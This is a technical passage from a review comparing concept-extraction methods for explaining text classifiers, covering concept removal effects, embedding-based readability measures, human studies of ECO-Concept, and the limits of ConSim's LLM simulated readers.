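One can't rank the methods by combining results from different studies, either. FACE beats CRAFT on deletion and the SAE beats CRAFT under SURF, but these results don't show whether FACE or the SAE explains a given ResNet-50 better. A developer may choose FaCT because it loses little accuracy, but FaCT doesn't help explain a network already in use. General methods should have their greatest advantage on vision transformers that are already trained, but the benchmark tests only two methods on them, using one age-estimation task, and one of those methods failed.

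## How the methods compare on text classifiers

One large study has compared extraction methods on text classifiers, and it meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Le Bail and colleagues applied five methods to the same layers of the same networks, and had each method find 20 concepts shared by all classes. They used seven language models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), on four tasks: sorting AG News stories into four topics, labeling IMDB film reviews positive or negative, detecting offensive tweets, and rating tweets as positive, neutral or negative. They fine-tuned five of the models for each task. For Mistral and Llama, they left the weights unchanged and trained a prompt instead.

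ICA and a plain TopK SAE find their concepts from activations alone. ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and ClassifSAE also use the language model's predictions. ClassifSAE uses them to train a small classifier to imitate the model's labels.

### What happens when a concept is removed

All five methods recover most of the labels. On BERT, averaged over the four tasks, recovery accuracy is 99.5% for ICA, 99.3% for HI-Concept, 97.7% for ClassifSAE, 97.4% for the plain SAE and 96.5% for ConceptSHAP. The methods differ much more in how often removing a single concept flips the label. The table shows this rate as a percentage of the texts in which the concept is active.

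| Method | BERT | DeBERTa | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | GPT-J 6B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7 | 33.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 7.3 |
| Plain SAE | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 17.6 |

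HI-Concept leads on six of the seven models, which is expected because its training loss includes a proxy for this measure. Its effect also varies widely between models. On film reviews, removing a concept found by HI-Concept flips 59.3% of GPT-J's labels and 0.5% of Llama's. Le Bail and colleagues used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much of this variation comes from the models and how much from chance.

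ClassifSAE ranks first on average on Llama, but the plain SAE flips more labels on both tweet tasks (18.9% against 10.8%, and 28.8% against 19.7%). ClassifSAE flips more on news stories and especially on film reviews (22.3% against 6.2%). The plain SAE's 28.8% needs some caution, because its reconstruction keeps only 70.5% of Llama's labels on that task. The evaluators remove concepts from the reconstruction, so some of those flips may restore Llama's original label.

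This conditional measure favours rarely active concepts, such as ClassifSAE's. Multiplying each method's effect by its share of active texts gives a rough estimate of the effect over all texts. On BERT this is about 0.9% for ClassifSAE and 2.5% for ICA, so their order reverses. On Llama, ClassifSAE drops from first place to fourth at about 1.8%, compared with nearly 7% for the plain SAE.

A classifier may use a concept that has a low number in the table. On film reviews, removing a ConceptSHAP concept flipped no labels for DeBERTa, Pythia 410M or GPT-J, although its 20 concepts together recovered more than 99% of the labels. The most likely explanation is that several concepts carry the same information, which can easily happen with 20 concepts and only two classes. ICA has a further problem, shared with PCA, in that a score of zero means an average amount of the concept, not its absence.

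Removing several concepts together gets around the duplication. Using Pythia 1B to classify news stories, Le Bail and colleagues assigned each concept to the class in which it was most active, then removed a growing share of each class's concepts. Accuracy fell faster and more steadily with ClassifSAE than with the other methods. With the plain SAE, the drop was smaller and caught up only when all the concepts of a class were gone, apparently because the remaining concepts carried much of the same information as the removed ones.

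ClassifSAE extends a plain SAE with a small classifier, trained together with the SAE, and a penalty on frequently active concepts. In the same setting, the joint training increased the effect of removing a concept. The penalty made the concepts easier to read. ClassifSAE also takes much less time to train than the methods that have to run part of the language model. For news stories on Llama, training took 14 minutes with ClassifSAE, 46 minutes with ConceptSHAP and 84 minutes with HI-Concept.

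A short list of concepts can suggest why a classifier made a mistake. Pythia 1B labelled a report of Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news instead of sport. Three ClassifSAE concepts were active: two associated with sport, and one associated with world news that activated strongly on the agency tag "(AFP) AFP". The tag is a plausible cause of the mistake, and one could test this by deleting it and running the classifier again. HI-Concept's active concepts did not point to a comparable explanation.

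### Measuring readability with embeddings

Removing concepts does not show whether people can understand them. Asking people is slow, so researchers use embeddings, which are vectors that a separate language model computes to represent the meaning of a word or sentence. Li and colleagues' measure, *EmbCos*, averages the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the words that activate a concept most. Le Bail and colleagues report that this kind of similarity correlates strongly with human judgments of how interpretable a concept is.

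*ConceptSim* applies the idea to sentences, which suits concepts that describe a whole text:

ConceptSim of a concept = average of cos(e(s), e(s′)) over all pairs of sentences s and s′ that activate it,

where e(s) is the embedding of sentence s. Many concept scores are small but not quite zero, so the researchers first split each concept's scores into a low and a high group and count only the high group as active. To get one number per method, they average over concepts, weighting each by its number of sentence pairs. Suppose that one concept is active in 3 sentences with a similarity of 0.9 and another in 1,000 sentences with a similarity of 0.1. The first has 3 pairs and the second 499,500, so the method scores 0.1 and not 0.5. This keeps a few rare, tidy concepts from hiding a vague one that is active everywhere.

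Some data sets contain more similar sentences than others, so the researchers standardise the result. A value of 0 means sentences sharing a concept are no more alike than random pairs, and 1 means they are one standard deviation more alike.

| Method | Standardised ConceptSim, lowest to highest over seven models |
|---|---|
| ICA | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| HI-Concept | 0.06 to 0.20 |
| Plain SAE | 0.06 to 0.31 |
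| ConceptSHAP | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| ClassifSAE | 0.35 to 0.47 |

ClassifSAE has the highest value on every model except Llama, where ConceptSHAP is slightly ahead. Part of this lead arises because ClassifSAE's training discourages concepts that are active almost everywhere, which weighting by pairs penalizes. The lead is also moderate, at less than half a standard deviation above random pairs.

On film reviews, the plain SAE does slightly better than ClassifSAE for BERT, DeBERTa and Pythia 410M, although Le Bail and colleagues state that ClassifSAE performs best for every combination of model and task. All the unstandardised ConceptSim values for film reviews lie between 0.29 and 0.32, so the metric hardly distinguishes the methods there, possibly because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. For example, two reviews can share the concept "disappointed by the ending" but discuss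 completely different films.

ConceptSim also does not penalise a concept for being too broad. A concept that amounts to "this is a sports story" will score well because sports stories resemble one another.

### ECO-Concept and human readers

Sun and colleagues trained ECO-Concept, a text classifier, to base its decisions on 20 readable concepts. It was at least as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven tasks they tested. The two had the same accuracy to three decimal places on four tasks, and ECO-Concept was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate on the other three.

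ECO-Concept's concepts also appear clearer than those of ConceptSHAP, COCKATIEL (the text version of CRAFT) and ProtoTEx, a classifier that compares texts with learned prototypes. Depending on the task, between 60% and 85% of ECO-Concept's concepts had an identifiable meaning, compared with 35% to 65% for COCKATIEL, 25% to 80% for ConceptSHAP and 20% to 45% for ProtoTEx. However, Sun and colleagues summarised every method's concepts with the prompt that also guides ECO-Concept's training, which gives their own method an advantage.

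The tests with people are more convincing. In one, participants saw four texts and had to pick out the one that didn't share the concept. They were right 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept, compared with 25% for guessing. ECO-Concept had the highest success rate on all seven tasks, with COCKATIEL close behind on two.

In another test, Sun and colleagues asked participants to predict the classifier's output on the two tasks that people found hardest, first without an explanation and then with one.

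| Explanation | Beer reviews: correct guesses | News stories: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Participants in this test saw the explanation of the output they had to guess. An explanation that highlights "wonderful aroma" as a reason for the rating nearly gives the rating away, whether or not the classifier used that phrase. The results therefore show that people can read the answer off the explanation, not that they have learned how the classifier works. On beer reviews, average confidence was slightly lower with ECO-Concept's explanations (4.45) than with none (4.52), even though Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations increase trust.

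None of these tests measures faithfulness. The comparison also involves different classifiers, since ECO-Concept and ProtoTEx are classifiers with built-in explanations, while COCKATIEL and ConceptSHAP explain an existing network.

### Using an SAE to look for a classifier's mistakes

In the more recent *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, an interactive tool that lets researchers examine text classifiers through their concepts. Their main example is a BERT model trained on AG News. They train the SAE on the activations of every token rather than on one vector per text, and give it 6,144 concepts, eight of which can be active for any token.

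SAEfarer ranks the 6,144 concepts by their association with the classifier's predictions and errors, since there are too many to read through. For each concept, it collects the texts in which at least one token activates the concept, then counts those texts by predicted and true label. A user can then find, for example, the concepts whose texts the classifier most often labels "business" when the true topic is science and technology.

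This ranking finds correlations. A concept that appears in many misclassified texts may have caused the mistakes, or it may just be common in texts that are difficult for other reasons. Ranking by percentage also favours rare concepts, because a concept active in only two texts has a 100% error rate if the classifier gets both wrong. The ranking is useful for choosing which concepts to test by removal, but it doesn't replace that test.

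In a study by Kerrigan and colleagues, five PhD students who work on interpretability tried the tool for half an hour each. They liked the rankings but had doubts about the SAE. Some concepts had no clear meaning, and it was hard to reproduce a concept's behaviour by typing in new text, partly because a token's activations also depend on words outside the displayed snippet. For some concepts with high error rates, the students couldn't tell from the snippets alone whether the classifier or the data set's label was wrong. The study did not compare extractors, so it doesn't affect the ranking of methods, but it suggests that a concept can look clear in its top examples and still be hard to define.

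### ConSim and the simulated reader

*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations of it. ConSim, a framework by Poché and colleagues, tests this in three phases without revealing the answers.

1. In the initial phase, the reader gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the important concepts for each class.
2. In the learning phase, the reader sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction.
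3. In the evaluation phase, the reader predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, with no explanations.

The score is the share of correct predictions. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a reader can't get a high score just by solving the task well.

Hiring enough human readers for a large comparison would cost too much, so language models take their place. GPT-4o-mini served as the reader in 24,560 settings (the paper's appendix gives 23,360), at a total cost of about seven dollars. The settings differed in data set, classifier, extractor, number of concepts, concept naming method and prompt type. The prompts listed a few typical words for each concept and marked its importance with one or two plus or minus signs.

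Scores from different settings aren't comparable, because some tasks are harder than others. Poché and colleagues therefore compare two methods only in settings that are otherwise the same, and count how often each one wins. A method's rank depends on how many other methods it beats or ties by that count.

| Rank | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | NMF |
| 2 | SAE and ICA (tied) |
| 4 | the network's own activations, each treated as a concept |
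| 5 | no explanation |
| 6 | PCA |
| 7 | SVD |

NMF also ranked first when two Gemini models stood in for the reader in a smaller set of experiments. Its lead is less certain than these results suggest, because it could run only on the two classifiers that Poché and colleagues had fine-tuned to have non-negative activations. On one of them, treating the raw activations as concepts did better than NMF.

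Counting wins also ignores how large each win is. Suppose method X scores 0.60, 0.65 and 0.40 in three settings and method Y scores 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. X ranks higher because it wins two of the three comparisons, although Y has the higher average (0.62 versus 0.55).

SVD did better than other methods on several of the usual metrics, but the simulated reader did worse with its explanations than with none. Poché and colleagues think this is because SVD and PCA pack the information from all the texts into as few directions as possible, which helps reconstruction but makes each direction hard to interpret. NMF and SAEs spread the information over more concepts and use only some of them for each text. Across all methods, higher simulatability did go with better faithfulness metrics and simpler explanations, so the metrics are still useful, but the SVD result shows that they shouldn't be used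 alone.

One problem with these results was that explanations clearly helped only when the prompts hid the class names, for instance by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini did about as well without an explanation as with one. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was taking a shortcut instead of using the concepts.

### How a simulated reader can bypass the explanation

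In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which has the same first author, followed up this suspicion. It repeated the experiments with Qwen-3.5-9B as the main reader, 50 random seeds, and Semi-NMF in place of NMF. The ranking was broadly the same, though the SAE now came first. The SAE, ICA and Semi-NMF did better than no explanation, while PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom.

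With real class names, the SAE beat each of the other extractors in 60% to 66% of comparisons, but its average advantage was only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points, or one or two predictions in a hundred. Adding explanations of any kind changed the scores by similarly small amounts. Word-importance scores and written justifications did no better than concepts.

The researchers propose that the simulated readers mostly solve the classification task themselves. Several experiments support this.

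One prompt gave readers no information about the classifier, only the task description and the class names. Readers still scored above 0.7 on several data sets. Because the classifier is wrong on half of the texts, a reader that always gives the true label scores 0.5. To reach 0.7, a reader has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The readers could do this presumably because the same texts are hard for both them and the classifier.

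Without any examples of the classifier's predictions, all four language models in the study gave the true label for over 90% of the IMDB film reviews. They agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53%, because they were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output.

A reader gave the same label under two different prompts 77% to 90% of the time, even when one prompt contained no examples or explanations.

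One classifier uses biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. The SAE's main concept for "dentist" had typical words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's main concept for "dentist" counted against the class and had typical words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". The average score was 0.712 with either explanation.

**Explicit instructions.** Telling the reader to reproduce another classifier's output, even where it would disagree, generally lowered the scores.

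Explanations helped more on a task with easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance. This fits the proposal too, since readers did less well on that task on their own. But none of the experiments proves that the readers ignored the explanations, because a reader could take an explanation into account and still arrive at the same label. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four language models, explanations tended to lower the scores.

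Hiding the class names creates a new shortcut, though it was meant to close the earlier one. The researchers showed this with a made-up explanation called *classes-as-concepts*, in which each class has a single concept, its own name. This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works. But when the labels are hidden, it reveals that "Class_0" means "surgeon", so the reader can go back to solving the task. In that setting it beat every real explanation, scoring 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the SAE. With the real class names, it was no better than no explanation.

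Together, the two findings cast more doubt on ConSim's ranking than either does alone. Explanations help a lot when the reader doesn't know which label is which, though none helps as much as a list of the class names, and they add a point or two when the reader already knows. Most of the benefit to readers who don't know the names may therefore come from revealing them. NMF would then rank first because its typical words identify the classes well. In ConSim's example prompt, one NMF concept consists of "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel", which comes close to naming the class.

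Such a concept can still be faithful. A network trained to recognise attorneys may well have a direction for "attorney", and an explanation that reports this direction would then be correct. But the score doesn't distinguish this explanation from one made by repeating the class names without examining the network.

The simulated readers may also have been too weak to learn from the explanations. The largest had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the researchers did not let any of them reason before answering. A stronger model might follow the explanations more closely, but it might also be better at solving the task without them. The researchers recommend choosing tasks that the reader can't easily solve, testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, using several language models as readers, and always including classes-as-concepts as a baseline. If an explanation doesn't beat this baseline,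 the test hasn't shown that it conveys anything specific to the classifier.

### General extractors and methods adapted to text

Comparing ClassifSAE with the plain SAE comes closest to isolating the benefit of adapting an extractor to text classification. The benefit is large on BERT and DeBERTa, where removing ClassifSAE's concepts has four to five times the effect of removing the plain SAE's. It is small on Llama and disappears on Mistral. Readability improves on all seven models. But ClassifSAE is close to a general extractor, since neither of its additions depends on the input being text. HI-Concept, which had the largest effects on six models, is also a general extractor. The results are therefore a reason to prefer extractors that use the model's predictions, but not to prefer extractors designed for text.

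ECO-Concept, which depends on text, has the best results with human readers but can't explain an existing classifier. COCKATIEL, which can explain existing classifiers, scored only 1.6 and 3.4 points lower than ECO-Concept when people guessed the output.

For someone choosing among explanations, the disagreements between the measures matter more than the ranking of methods. ICA has the highest recovery accuracy on BERT, but removing one of its concepts rarely changes a label, and sentences that share an ICA concept are barely more alike than random ones. HI-Concept has high recovery accuracy and large effects but low readability. In ConSim, ICA ranks well above PCA, but the two have identical fidelity with the same number of concepts, so the difference must come from the directions each method finds and the words used to describe them.

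A method should therefore have to pass several tests. Le Bail and colleagues measured completeness, removal and readability but used no simulated or human readers. Poché and colleagues used simulated readers but didn't test HI-Concept or ClassifSAE. Both studies left out SURF, a key test of the importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja ran it only on image networks, but it would work on any text classifier that ends in a single linear layer.
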